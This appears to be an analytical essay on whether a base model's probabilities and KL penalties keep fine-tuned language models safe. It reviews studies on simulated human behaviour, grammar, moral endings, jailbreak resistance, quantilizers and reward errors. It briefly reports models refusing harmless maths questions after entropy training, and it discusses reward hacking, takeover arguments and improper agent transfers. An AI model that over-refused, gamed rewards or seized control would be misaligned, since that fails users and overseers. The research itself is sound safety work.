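Most people who simulate human behaviour use instruction-tuned models, and these models' answers vary too little. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, none of them a pure base model, on 12 tasks drawn mainly from economic games with 6,279 players and personality questionnaires from 1,886 people. On nine tasks, it measured the distance between each model's distribution of answers and the human one. Even the best model's distance averaged 4.6 times what random differences between samples of people would produce.

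The general-purpose models came fairly close to the human average but had only 53% to 70% of the human standard deviation. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on people's choices in experiments, had 93%. A narrower spread makes an enormous difference to rare behaviour. The last column of this table shows what would happen to an outcome three standard deviations above the mean, which about 1 person in 740 exceeds, if all the distributions were bell-shaped and had the same mean:

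| Model | Standard deviation relative to people's | Chance of exceeding the same outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur-70B | 0.93 | 1 in 1,600 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 1 in 110,000 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 0.63 | 1 in 1 million |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.53 | 1 in 130 million |

Real answers have fixed limits and often don't follow a bell curve, so these are only illustrations. But they show how a model can predict the average person's answer well and still almost never produce the answers that unusual people give.

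Jang and colleagues found an extreme case of this when they asked GPT-4o to answer 100 opinion survey questions as each of 100 people with different backgrounds. They repeated a sample of these requests 50 times each, and in 57% of cases the answer never changed. The combined answers had a total variation distance of 0.46 from the real survey results. When they instead asked the model once per question to estimate how the public would answer, the distance was 0.22. A chatbot's explicit estimate of what people do can therefore be a much better guide than its simulated choices.

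### Models trained on human behaviour

Further training can also make a model more human-like, as it did with Centaur. Its developers trained it on Psych-101, a predecessor of Psych-201, with 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Binz and colleagues found that its predictions on tasks outside its training data improved by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. That is about twice the loss from ordinary post-training, though the estimate is rather uncertain because it is based on few tasks. Centaur is better at describing groups than individuals. Of the 20 models in BehaviorBench, it ranked second at matching distributions of answers but eighteenth at predicting particular people.

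To test how far this kind of training carries over, Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 base models with up to 14 billion parameters on Psych-101. For new participants in familiar experiments, all 14 beat the best untrained base model in the study, Qwen3-14B. On 18 unfamiliar experiments, only three did. This is a harsh comparison because most of the 14 are much smaller than Qwen3-14B, and larger models were better at unfamiliar tasks both before and after the training. Still, an excellent score on familiar experiments is weak evidence of how well a model will do on unfamiliar ones.

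Oh and Gobet also checked whether the trained models were merely continuing the pattern of each participant's earlier choices. When the researchers hid the content of the stimuli and the feedback but left the choices visible, the models lost 76% of what they had learned and did worse than chance. The predictions therefore depended on what the participants had seen, as human choices do.

Chiron, a more recent model, was trained on questionnaires, personal writing and published social science experiments. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports that it predicted individual answers with 50% accuracy, compared with 39% to 42% for leading general-purpose models. The gap was much larger when the models simulated whole experiments, with an average error in effect size of 0.22 for Chiron and between 1.25 and 3.90 for the general-purpose models.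 Effect size is usually the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation within them. If a model gets the difference right but has only a quarter of the human standard deviation, an effect of 0.5 becomes an effect of 2.

Chiron's responses have a realistic spread because it was trained to produce one. Ye and colleagues rarely had individual responses from the experiments, so they created virtual participants whose answers matched the published averages, standard deviations and effects. This was sensible, but two distributions with the same average and standard deviation can have very different extremes, so Chiron's success is weak evidence about the rarest responses.

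### Rare and consequential actions

None of these studies shows how well any model's small probabilities match the frequency of rare and serious acts. The participants pressed keys, played games, filled in questionnaires or responded to written scenarios. Somebody can say in a survey that they would return extra change without giving up any money, as they would have to at the till. Researchers also can't ethically give thousands of people a real opportunity to embezzle and count how many take it.

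In any case, the samples are too small to measure the rates of rare acts. If none of the 1,886 people who supplied the questionnaires in BehaviorBench had given a certain response, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 630. Researchers therefore cannot use such data to tell whether a model that puts the rate at 1 in 1,000 is more accurate than one that puts it at 1 in a million. Psych-201 has over 100 times as many participants, but they are divided among hundreds of experiments.

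Official records could in principle do better, because they cover more people and more serious conduct. Plečko and colleagues include questions on cocaine and heroin, for example. But they chose a distance measure that is insensitive to low-probability events, and the two lowest answers to their direct question about percentages are "0%" and "0%–5%". A model that estimated heroin use in some group at 1 in 50 and one that estimated it at 1 in 50,000 could both choose "0%–5%" and receive the same score.

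## Probable text and acceptable conduct

Even if a base model's probabilities matched human behaviour exactly, the third link, from behaviour to acceptability, could still fail, because people often do things that they and others consider wrong. Similarly, people often write ungrammatical sentences. Linguists have measured the difference between probable and grammatical sentences far more thoroughly than anyone has measured the difference between probable and acceptable conduct.

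### Probable sentences and grammatical sentences

In 1957, the linguist Noam Chomsky published the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". English speakers recognise it as grammatical, but they do not accept the same words in reverse order. Both strings would have been extremely improbable at the time, so a low probability alone cannot show that a sentence is ungrammatical.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain this by dividing the writing of a sentence into two steps. A writer has a message, and then expresses it either correctly or with an error. The probability of a string s is

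P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

where m is the message, g records whether the writer expresses it grammatically, and the sum runs over every message and both values of g. Hu and colleagues assume that each message has exactly one correct wording, that errors are rare, and that some messages do not attract far more errors than others. If ε is the chance of an error and a writer could make any of K different errors, the sum reduces to roughly

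P(correct sentence) ≈ P(m)

P(sentence with one particular error) ≈ P(m) × ε / K

Suppose writers make an error 1% of the time and there are 100 possible errors. A particular faulty sentence is then 10,000 times less probable than the correct one, a difference of 9.2 nats. But the probabilities of messages can differ by much more than that:

| Message | Correct sentence | Sentence with one particular error |
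|---|---|---|
| Common | 1 in 10⁸ | 1 in 10¹² |
| Rare | 1 in 10¹⁶ | 1 in 10²⁰ |

For each message, the correct sentence is more probable than the faulty one. But the faulty sentence for the common message is 10,000 times as probable as the correct sentence for the rare one, so no probability cut-off could separate correct sentences from faulty ones.

GPT-2, for example, gives a higher probability to "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about more than one moon. Similarly, a model that has learned the grammar could still give "He went to the store herself" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store herself", because few people are called Cordelia.

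Hu and colleagues tested their account on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, using base models with up to 70 billion parameters. The results mostly fitted the account. The log-probabilities of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in each pair were correlated, and the correlation was generally weaker when the two sentences differed more in meaning. Where people had rated the sentences, pairs with larger differences in ratings tended to have larger differences in log-probability.

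On the English pairs, the models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time. The researchers also pooled all the English sentences and measured how often a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. This measure, called AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It never exceeded 0.75, even when the researchers averaged the log-probability over the length of the sentence or corrected for the frequency of its words.

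Hu and colleagues find this result counterintuitive, because language models almost always write grammatical sentences. The example above suggests how both can be true. If writers make errors 1% of the time whatever their message, 99% of the sentences drawn from the distribution will be correct, even though a single sentence's probability is weak evidence of whether it is correct. Likewise, a model that imitated people who behave well 99% of the time would itself behave well 99% of the time, but the probability of a proposed act could still be a poor guide to whether the act was acceptable.

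### Grammar in a model's internal states

Base models seem to learn more about grammar than their probabilities show. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for this knowledge with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity at the end of a sentence. They trained it on 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books, and on copies they had damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then tested it on sentences that linguists had labelled, whose errors are usually subtler. In "The key to the cabinets are on the table", for example, the verb agrees with the nearby "cabinets" instead of "key".

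In six base models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the probe identified grammatical English sentences better than average log-probability did. The English probe also worked in other languages. With Gemma 2 9B, it had an AUC of 0.83 in Swedish and 0.65 in Russian, compared with 0.66 and 0.47 for log-probability. Probability did best on matched pairs in Dutch, where it was right 86% of the time and the probe 84%.

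The probe did worse than probability at a different task, telling plausible sentences from implausible ones when both were grammatical. This suggests that the probe had found something fairly specific to grammar, whereas probability mixes grammar with meaning. In earlier work on impossible events, the network's internal activity similarly separated two kinds of sentence that could not be told apart by probability. However, a probe shows only that the information is available inside the network, not that the model uses it when it writes.

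### What people do and what they approve of

Psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which are about what people usually do, from injunctive norms, which are about what people approve of. The two often agree, but they can come apart in either direction:

| | People approve | People disapprove |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Answering a parent's phone call | Exaggerating on a dating profile |
| Rare | Giving a kidney to a stranger | Selling fake cancer medicine |

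In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) asked people to rate acts from −10 (very wrong) to +10 (very virtuous). Donating a kidney to save a stranger's life averaged 9.1, and selling counterfeit cancer medicine to desperate patients averaged −8.1. Hardly anyone does either, so a system that blocked every improbable act would block both. It would also allow common forms of dishonesty, such as exaggerating in a dating profile.

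Comparing two versions of the same message solves much of the problem for grammar, but comparing two acts in the same situation works much less well for conduct. Errors are rare for nearly every message, so the more probable version is usually the correct one, whereas wrongdoing is common in some situations. If 60% of people exaggerate on their dating profiles, a perfect model of human behaviour will give exaggeration a higher probability than honesty. If one person in 10,000 would give a kidney to a stranger, the model will make declining 9,999 times as probable as donating, even though donating is acceptable.

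People infer what is acceptable partly from what is common, and this is often sensible. A driver in a foreign city who sees every car turn right at a red light can reasonably conclude that it is legal there, because local drivers probably know the rules. The inference is weaker for acts that benefit the person who does them and are seldom punished, because these may be common even though everyone knows they are wrong.

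*Exploring Value Biases* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) reviews psychological research showing that what people consider normal, and what first comes to their minds, depends not only on how frequent something is but also on how good it is. Someone asked for a normal amount of television may therefore give a number between the average and the ideal. Writers presumably do the same, so a base model that learns from text what is "normal" learns a mixture of what is common and what people approve of.

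### Moral and immoral endings to the same story

A direct test of the third link is whether a model gives moral conduct a higher probability than immoral conduct. In *HISTOIRESMORALES*, Leteno, Proskurina and colleagues (2025) ran this test on a collection of 12,000 short English stories and their own French translation of it. Each story states a moral rule, a situation and a character's intention, then gives two alternative endings, one that respects the rule and one that breaks it. In one story, the rule is that it is hurtful not to answer a parent's phone calls. Todd is with friends and wants to go to a bar when his parents ring. In one ending he answers, promises to call back later and goes to the bar, and in the other he ignores the call and goes.

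The researchers scored the full text with each ending, mainly by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average surprisal per token. They also described the situations to an instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B and asked which of the two actions it would choose. Here are the shares of English stories in which the moral action came out ahead:

| Measure | Mistral 7B, tuned | Mistral 7B, base |
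|---|---|---|
| Lower perplexity | 46.3% | 44.3% |
| Higher total probability | 51.2% | 49.7% |
| Higher probability after adjusting for length | 51.0% | 48.6% |
| Chosen when asked | 93.8% | not tested |

The tuned model chose the moral action about twice as often as that action had the lower perplexity. This is probably because the model draws on what it has learned about what people approve of when asked to choose, but on what happens in stories when continuing one. Leteno and colleagues conclude that language models are generally aligned with human moral norms by default, but they base this on tuned models' answers, and the base model's probabilities don't support it.

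CroissantLLM, a smaller model trained on both English and French, did slightly better. Its base version favoured the moral ending in 50% to 53% of English stories and 51% to 57% of French ones, depending on the measure.

#### Length and design

The length of the endings explains little of this. The immoral endings averaged 17.5 tokens in English, only about 1% more than the moral ones at 17.3, and none of the three measures shows a preference for moral endings in the base version of Mistral. Length may partly explain the five-percentage-point difference between total probability and perplexity, because an extra token always lowers a text's total probability but can also lower its perplexity if it is easy to predict.

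More importantly, every story has one moral and one immoral ending, so even a model that had learned this collection perfectly would expect a moral ending half the time. The test does not measure whether a model has learned how often people answer their parents' calls, because the collection does not record that.

The two endings also say different things about the same situation, in different words, and these differences can hide a moral preference. Suppose that being immoral lowers an ending's log-probability by 1 nat on average, and that the unrelated differences between endings have a standard deviation of 8 nats. If those differences follow a bell curve, the moral ending will be more probable in only 55% of stories. Results close to 50% therefore rule out a large effect of morality on the probability of these endings, but a modest one could easily go unnoticed.

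The researchers included the moral rule in the text they scored. A story that opens by condemning people who ignore their parents' calls may well be about someone who ignores one, so stating the rule could make the immoral ending more probable. Leaving out the rule made little difference when they asked the tuned model to choose (its rate of moral choices fell from 94% to 92%), but they always included the rule when they compared probabilities.

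### What a model can tell apart

The base version of Mistral could distinguish moral from immoral endings, even though its probabilities favoured neither. Leteno and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to train it on pairs of endings, rewarding the moral ending in some runs and the immoral one in others. Its preferences on new stories began to shift after training on 84 pairs. After 840, it almost always favoured the kind of ending that had been rewarded, and its scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. Training it to favour immoral endings was about as easy as training it to favour moral ones. So few examples could hardly teach a model the difference between right and wrong in situations as varied as gambling, tipping and friendship. It is much more likely that pretraining had already taught it most of the distinction, and the extra training made its probabilities depend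 on it.

Researchers had found signs of such knowledge in much older models. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases of What Is Right and Wrong to Do*, Schramowski and colleagues (2021) found a direction in BERT's internal representations along which the positions of phrases describing actions agreed well with people's judgements of whether one should do them. They also used this direction to steer GPT-2 away from toxic text. The result supports the common reading that text contains human morality, but it concerns internal representations, not probabilities. GPT-2 would not have needed steering if its probabilities had already followed the same direction.

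#### Perplexity and ratings

Cho and colleagues compared perplexity with moral and grammatical acceptability. They wrote sentences about 17 acts, from very immoral to very moral, each in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, so morality and grammar varied independently across the 68 sentences. They then asked Qwen2.5 7B, an instruction-tuned model, to rate each sentence for both. Its moral ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with people's.

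A sentence's perplexity correlated with the model's grammar rating (−0.59) but not significantly with its moral rating (−0.15). The model tended to assign lower probability to ungrammatical sentences than to grammatical ones, but not noticeably lower probability to immoral sentences than to moral ones. The study covered only 17 different acts, so it could have missed a moderate relationship. Still, its result fits the one from the moral stories, and here the same tuned model produced both the accurate moral ratings and the perplexities that were uninformative about morality.

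#### Value entanglement

The study by Cho and colleagues mainly tested for value entanglement, their term for confusing different kinds of goodness, and found it in many models. Qwen2.5 7B gave the sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" an average of −3.8 for grammar, although it has no errors. Across the 68 sentences, the correlation between morality and grammar ratings was 0.05 for people and 0.46 for the model.

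Moral content affected the models' grammar ratings, but grammatical errors hardly affected their moral ratings. Large proprietary models mostly kept grammar and morality separate. Keeping morality separate from economic value was harder. When a watch or clock appeared in the background of each act, many models' ratings of the object's economic value depended on whether the act was good or bad. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of value followed morality much more closely than retail price.

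Low probability does not seem to explain the correlation between the moral and grammar ratings, which was still 0.40 when Cho and colleagues chose versions of the sentences with similar perplexity at every level of grammar. They also calculated a direction inside the networks for each kind of value, much as Lepori and colleagues had done for impossible events. In both the base and tuned versions of three models, sentences that scored high on the moral direction also tended to score high on the grammatical direction. The researchers suspect that the many uses of words like "good" in pretraining text are responsible.

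A direction that separates grammatical from ungrammatical examples can also respond to moral content, which complicates the idea of replacing a model's probabilities with its internal representations. Wang and colleagues showed that their grammar probe was relatively insensitive to plausibility, but they did not test it on sentences about wrongdoing. Anyone using a "moral" direction as a safety measure would likewise have to check that it does not respond to something else, such as politeness or a happy ending.

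When Cho and colleagues removed the overlap by reversing the moral direction in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, the model's grammar ratings became closer to people's. Its estimates of economic value improved even more, and their correlation with real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55.

### Answers that lean towards an ideal

Some evidence suggests that models' outputs favour good conduct over common conduct. Sivaprasad and colleagues asked GPT-4 about quantities such as how many hours of television a person watches in a day. In separate prompts, they asked for the average, the ideal, and the first number that came to mind (the "sample"). In 24 of 36 categories, the sample was on the ideal side of the average, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time.

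The individual answers make this much less convincing:

| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television in a day | 3.4 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Lies in a week | 8.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Minutes late for an appointment | 14.4 | 0 | 3.1 |
| Percentage of students cheating on an exam | 67.3 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Times to check a phone in a day | 79.4 | 22.2 | 3.6 |
| Calories in a day | 2,400 | 2,000 | 3.7 |

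GPT-4's sample was between 2 and 4 in 25 of the 36 categories, whatever the scale of the question. For calories in a diet it was 3.7, which is nobody's ideal. GPT-4 may simply have been naming small numbers, which usually fall on the ideal side because most of the ideals are lower than the averages. A program that always answered "3" would have been on the ideal side in 26 categories, two more than GPT-4.

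Another test avoids this problem. The researchers invented a hobby called "glubbing" and gave GPT-4 a list of 100 people's weekly hours, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45. In some prompts, people with more hours had better grades and the text described the hobby as healthy. In others, fewer hours were better, and in a control condition there were no grades. GPT-4 reported the average accurately in all three conditions, but the first number it named shifted towards whichever end had the better grades. Since only the values attached to the hours had changed, this is good evidence that value can influence a model's answer, at least when the prompt makes the value of each number obvious.

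A later version of the study, *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025), describes models' answers as part descriptive and part prescriptive. The project's own summary, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), reports that the study covers 500 real concepts and 15 models, and that the samples overwhelmingly lean towards the ideal. The lean grows with model size and with instruction tuning or training on human feedback. The summary does not settle how much of the lean comes from pretraining.

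#### Typical people and average people

For real quantities, an answer can fall on the ideal side of the average without approval playing any part. Suppose that 80% of people tell 3 lies a week and the other 20% tell 30. The average is 8.4, so a model that answered as a randomly chosen person would give a number on the ideal side of the average 80% of the time. For many undesirable behaviours, a small minority is similarly responsible for much of the total.

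Tuning could strengthen the effect without adding a moral preference. Instruction-tuned models vary their answers too little, which Jang and colleagues trace to post-training. If such a model gives the most common answer nearly every time instead of 80% of the time, its answers will lean towards the ideal more consistently. This explanation doesn't work for glubbing, because the most common value of a bell curve is also its average. But it could account for some of the pattern across the 500 real concepts and some of the increase with tuning.

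The third link concerns a base model's raw probabilities, so asking a chatbot for the first number that comes to mind does not test it. A better test would compare the base model's full distribution over the possible numbers in an ordinary sentence with data on how people behave.

Even if a model's outputs do shift towards an ideal, the model might not be safer, because the ideal is its own, and *A Theory of LLM Sampling* reports that models' ideals often conflict with people's. In a medical example, GPT-4 played a doctor and tended to recommend recovery times shorter than its own estimate of the average, in line with its shorter ideal. Although a quick recovery is desirable, recommending too short a time could send patients home before they have recovered.

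### Confidence in a refusal

Some researchers use a model's confidence as a sign that its output is safe. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, collected the replies of four instruction-tuned models to 1,000 jailbreak prompts, which are designed to make a model ignore its safety training. They measured the entropy of each reply, which is the model's average uncertainty about the next token. Refusals had lower entropy than harmful replies in all four models. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusals averaged 0.48 and harmful replies averaged 1.16.

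The entropies of harmful replies and refusals overlap considerably. If entropy followed a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a random harmful reply would have higher entropy than a random refusal about 76% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B and 66% of the time in Llama 3.2 3B. For a single reply, confidence therefore separates safe from harmful text about as poorly as probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

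Entropy works much better as a training signal. Shen and colleagues had each model write several replies to the same prompt and rewarded those with lower entropy. Comparing replies to the same prompt removes many irrelevant differences, as does comparing sentences with the same message. Small advantages also accumulate over thousands of examples. After training on 15,000 prompts without labels, Llama 3.1 8B resisted 99% of attacks, up from 84%. The share fell to 72% when the researchers rewarded high entropy instead, and stayed at about 85% with random rewards. Rewarding low perplexity worked almost as well as rewarding low entropy.

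This is strong evidence that confidence and safety go together in these four models, but their developers had trained them to refuse. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference in entropy to that training, which makes a limited set of refusals highly predictable. They say that the models "know" when to refuse, but it is simpler to say that the models have learned a few standard refusals. A base model has had no such training. It might be very confident when continuing a dangerous recipe that appears on thousands of web pages, and much less confident about how a person would decline to provide one.

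Low entropy also does not show whether a refusal is justified. As training continued, the models became more conservative and sometimes refused harmless mathematical questions. Shen and colleagues recommend stopping training early or using a KL penalty.

The model resisted more attacks when that penalty was weaker, rising from 93.6% with β at 0.01 to 99.1% at 0.001 and 99.7% at 0.0001. But the weakest penalty also did the most damage to other abilities, lowering the score on one reasoning test by 5.6 percentage points. A stronger penalty preserved more of the starting model's abilities, but also more of its tendency to give in to attacks.

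## What staying close to a trusted model guarantees

The fourth link, from closeness to a base model to safety, is most likely to hold when the base model is completely trustworthy. Suppose a base model perfectly predicts the actions of people who hardly ever do anything terrible. How much of their good conduct remains after reinforcement learning depends on how far the training can move the model and how that distance is measured.

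### The argument for imitation

A model trained only to imitate people would be about as safe as the people it imitates. Cohen and Hutter argue this for the worst outcomes in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An advanced imitator should imitate people well, and an AI system that took control and let humanity die out would be an extremely poor imitation of any person.

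Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments for the opposite conclusion. In one, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a very good predictor has to choose what to think about, and that the part making these choices might seek power because power helps with most goals, including its own goal of accurate prediction. Cohen and Hutter reply that predicting someone's next action is a short-term goal. They add that this part's choices have only ever affected the computation around it, so the simplest account of the effects of those choices leaves out the outside world.

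The argument is most convincing for acts that nobody has ever committed, and much weaker for fraud, which people do commit. It also applies to a model of what people do rather than of everything they write, since many novels depict takeovers. A pure imitator is only about as capable as the people it imitates, which gives developers a reason to train it further.

### What a KL budget allows

A policy with a finite KL divergence from the base model never does anything to which the base model assigns zero probability, because doing so would make the divergence infinite.

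Cohen and colleagues see this as an advantage over total variation distance, because a limit of 0.01 on that distance would let a policy move 1% of its probability to something unthinkable. They also prove that under such a limit, even if the base model is a perfect copy of the trusted people, only the actions that earn the most reward become more probable, which is dangerous if the highest rewards come from cheating.

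Real language models give every token at least a tiny probability, so no string is impossible. The practical question is how much a policy can raise a very small probability.

Call the chance of some event q under the base model and p under the policy. Sort all possible episodes (everything that could happen during one task) into those that include the event and those that don't. The cheapest way to raise q to p is to multiply the probability of every episode in the first group by p/q and of every other episode by (1 − p)/(1 − q). Changing the proportions within a group would add to the divergence without making the event more likely. Therefore

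KL(policy || base) ≥ p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

*Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) lists this as a standard fact that holds for any event, including one that nobody foresaw or described to the model. The event can be in the outside world, such as a payment reaching the wrong account, as long as the world responds the same way to the same text whichever model writes it.

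A KL budget is the total divergence that a policy may accumulate over an episode. Setting the two sides of the inequality equal gives the highest chance that a budget allows:

| Chance under the base model | Budget of 0.1 nats | Budget of 1 nat | Budget of 10 nats | Budget that allows certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7% | 22% | 100% | 6.9 nats |
| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% | 13.8 nats |
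| 1 in a billion | 0.7% | 5.9% | 52% | 20.7 nats |

The last column is the event's surprisal under the base model. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) proves that, for a fixed budget, the limit falls very slowly as the event becomes rarer, in proportion to 1/ln(1/q). With a budget of 1 nat, making a one-in-a-million event a thousand times rarer lowers its limit from 9.5% to 5.9%.

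Papers often use a simpler limit, Pinsker's inequality, under which an event's probability can change by at most the square root of half the divergence. At 1 nat, that allows a change of up to 71 percentage points, so the two-outcome inequality gives a much tighter limit for rare events.

Most policies within a budget will stay well below these limits, but training that rewards the event pushes the policy towards them. Strong protection requires a very small budget. To guarantee that a one-in-a-million event stays below 1 in 1,000, the budget for the whole episode can be at most about 0.006 nats, and to guarantee that the event becomes no more than ten times as likely, at most about 0.000014 nats.

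### Totals and averages

Researchers often report KL divergence per token, which can make a large total divergence look negligible. Suppose an AI agent writes 10,000 tokens while managing a company's accounts, and diverges from the base model by an average of 0.001 nats per token. The total is 10 nats, which is enough to raise the chance of an improper transfer from one in a million to 76%.

The KL divergence for an episode is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so a policy can match the base model almost everywhere and use all its allowed divergence on the few tokens that begin the transfer. If the average divergence per token is held constant, a longer task also allows a larger total. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think about total KL divergence.

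Averaging over prompts hides large divergences in the same way. An average of 0.01 nats per prompt could mean 0.01 nats on every prompt, or 10 nats on one prompt in a thousand and none on the rest. The average also covers only the prompts that developers measured. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that a penalty calculated in the training context does not bound the divergence in plain chat.

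Even a small budget for each episode can allow many bad events in a large deployment. Over 10,000 jobs, the expected number with an improper transfer would be 0.01 for the base model, but could be about 120 for a policy with a budget of 0.1 nats per job.

### Limiting every ratio instead of the average

A limit on KL divergence allows such large increases because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. A policy can make one very unlikely action 10,000 times more likely and still have a small KL divergence. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer instead limits the ratio for every action.

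A quantilizer ranks the base model's possible actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction, in proportion to their base-model probabilities. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%, so no action can become more than ten times as probable as it was under the base model. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, reports that this limits the expected cost to 10 times that of the base distribution for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer.

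Two policies with the same KL divergence from the base model can have very different guarantees. A 0.1-quantilizer's KL divergence is ln(10), or about 2.3 nats. If the base model has a one-in-a-million chance of some bad event, the quantilizer's chance is at most 1 in 100,000. A policy limited only to a KL divergence of 2.3 nats could raise that chance to about 20%.

#### Conditions on the guarantee

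*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee holds. Carey divides performance into the reward that the designer wrote down and a hidden part that the designer left out. The guarantee requires a limit on how good the hidden part can be, although it can be arbitrarily bad. Taylor proved that, in this setting, no other strategy has a better guarantee than quantilization. If the hidden part has no limit in either direction, only pure imitation keeps a guarantee. This is because large hidden benefits in the base model's behaviour might be offsetting large hidden harms, and a quantilizer could select the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones.

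*When to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, describes this second case as more realistic for a fully general, autonomous system, because its actions can have complex long-term effects. The post leaves open whether some useful tasks meet Taylor's conditions.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games with misleading rewards. In one, a car had to climb out of a valley but earned reward for being far to the right, so an ordinary reinforcement learning agent stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish. Quantilizers did better than the ordinary agents in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation in only one and did somewhat worse than it in the other two. The tested quantilizers learned from samples of human play, so they only approximated the ones in the theorems.

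MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The tenfold limit applies to each choice, so after ten choices a particular sequence of actions could be 10¹⁰ times as probable as under the base distribution. Ranking whole episodes avoids this but takes a lot of computation. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* says the natural way to do this with a language model is to sample many outputs and return the best. With N samples, a bad event is at most N times as likely as in a single sample. Finding an output that the base model produces once in a million attempts takes about a million samples, which makes the guarantee a million times weaker. The post concludes that a quantilizer becomes more dangerous to the extent that it becomes more powerful than the base model. One commenter replies that quantilizers should be safer than unrestricted optimisers, not safer than the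 base model.

### What a KL penalty does

Most developers who control KL divergence use a penalty rather than a fixed budget. Early work on language models combined the two. According to Lambert, researchers chose a target divergence and kept adjusting the penalty weight β to reach it. With a fixed β, the divergence depends on how much reward the policy can gain by diverging.

The exact solution used in earlier sections comes from rearranging the objective. Dividing it by −β turns the problem into minimising the KL divergence from the policy to a single target distribution, plus a constant. The best policy is therefore the target itself:

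π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( R(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the rescaling factor. Suppose that an output has a probability of one in a million under the reference model, and earns one unit of reward more than any other output:

| Penalty weight β | Factor by which the odds rise | Probability under the best policy | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.0003% | 0.000001 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.015% | 0.0006 |
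| 0.1 | 22,000 | 2.2% | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 490 million | 99.8% | 13.8 |

The output's probability rises abruptly as β falls, reaching 50% at a β of about 0.072, where the reward advantage divided by β equals the output's surprisal of 13.8 nats. A developer who halves β from 0.1 to 0.05 to speed up learning could turn an occasional behaviour into a nearly certain one. Doubling the scale of the reward has the same effect, because only the ratio of reward to β matters.

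Reinforcement learning may not reach this solution. It learns from outputs the policy produces, and a one-in-a-million output will seldom appear in a short training run. Training is much more likely to find such an output if similar, less extreme outputs also earn extra reward, because the policy can then move towards it in steps.

### Errors in the reward

Even a bad output will become more common if its reward is too high. Developers usually justify the penalty on the grounds that it keeps the policy near text on which the reward is accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) test this justification mathematically in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They treat the reward as the sum of an output's true value and an error, and show that whether the justification holds depends on how common very large errors are.

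An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding some size falls more slowly than any exponential as the size grows. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t². A policy can then add at least 10 units to its average reward in any of these ways:

| Errors that the policy seeks out | Chance under the base model | Chance under the policy | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 |
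| Above 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁰ | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 |
| Above 10 million | 1 in 10¹⁴ | 1 in a million | 0.00002 |

The larger the reward errors, the less a policy needs to diverge from the base model to exploit them. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with heavy-tailed errors, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence. If true value is not heavy-tailed, these policies end up with no more of it than the base model. By contrast, if the chance of an error above t were e⁻ᵗ, which is not heavy-tailed, raising the average error by 10 units would require a divergence of at least 7.6 nats.

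"Catastrophic" here means that the training achieves nothing useful. A policy in the last row behaves like the base model in all but one in a million outputs, so it is dangerous only if those outputs do enormous harm. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase reward and divergence together than to find such a policy.

They found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences. Rewards for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat roughly followed a bell curve, although one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Producing the best of these 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of divergence from the trusted model and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

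If a reward model's errors have light tails and are independent of true value, weakening the KL penalty can raise true value without limit. But in earlier experiments, true value fell when policies optimised a reward model too strongly. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on true value in practice, and conclude that KL penalties alone cannot explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

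#### Rewards from automatic checks

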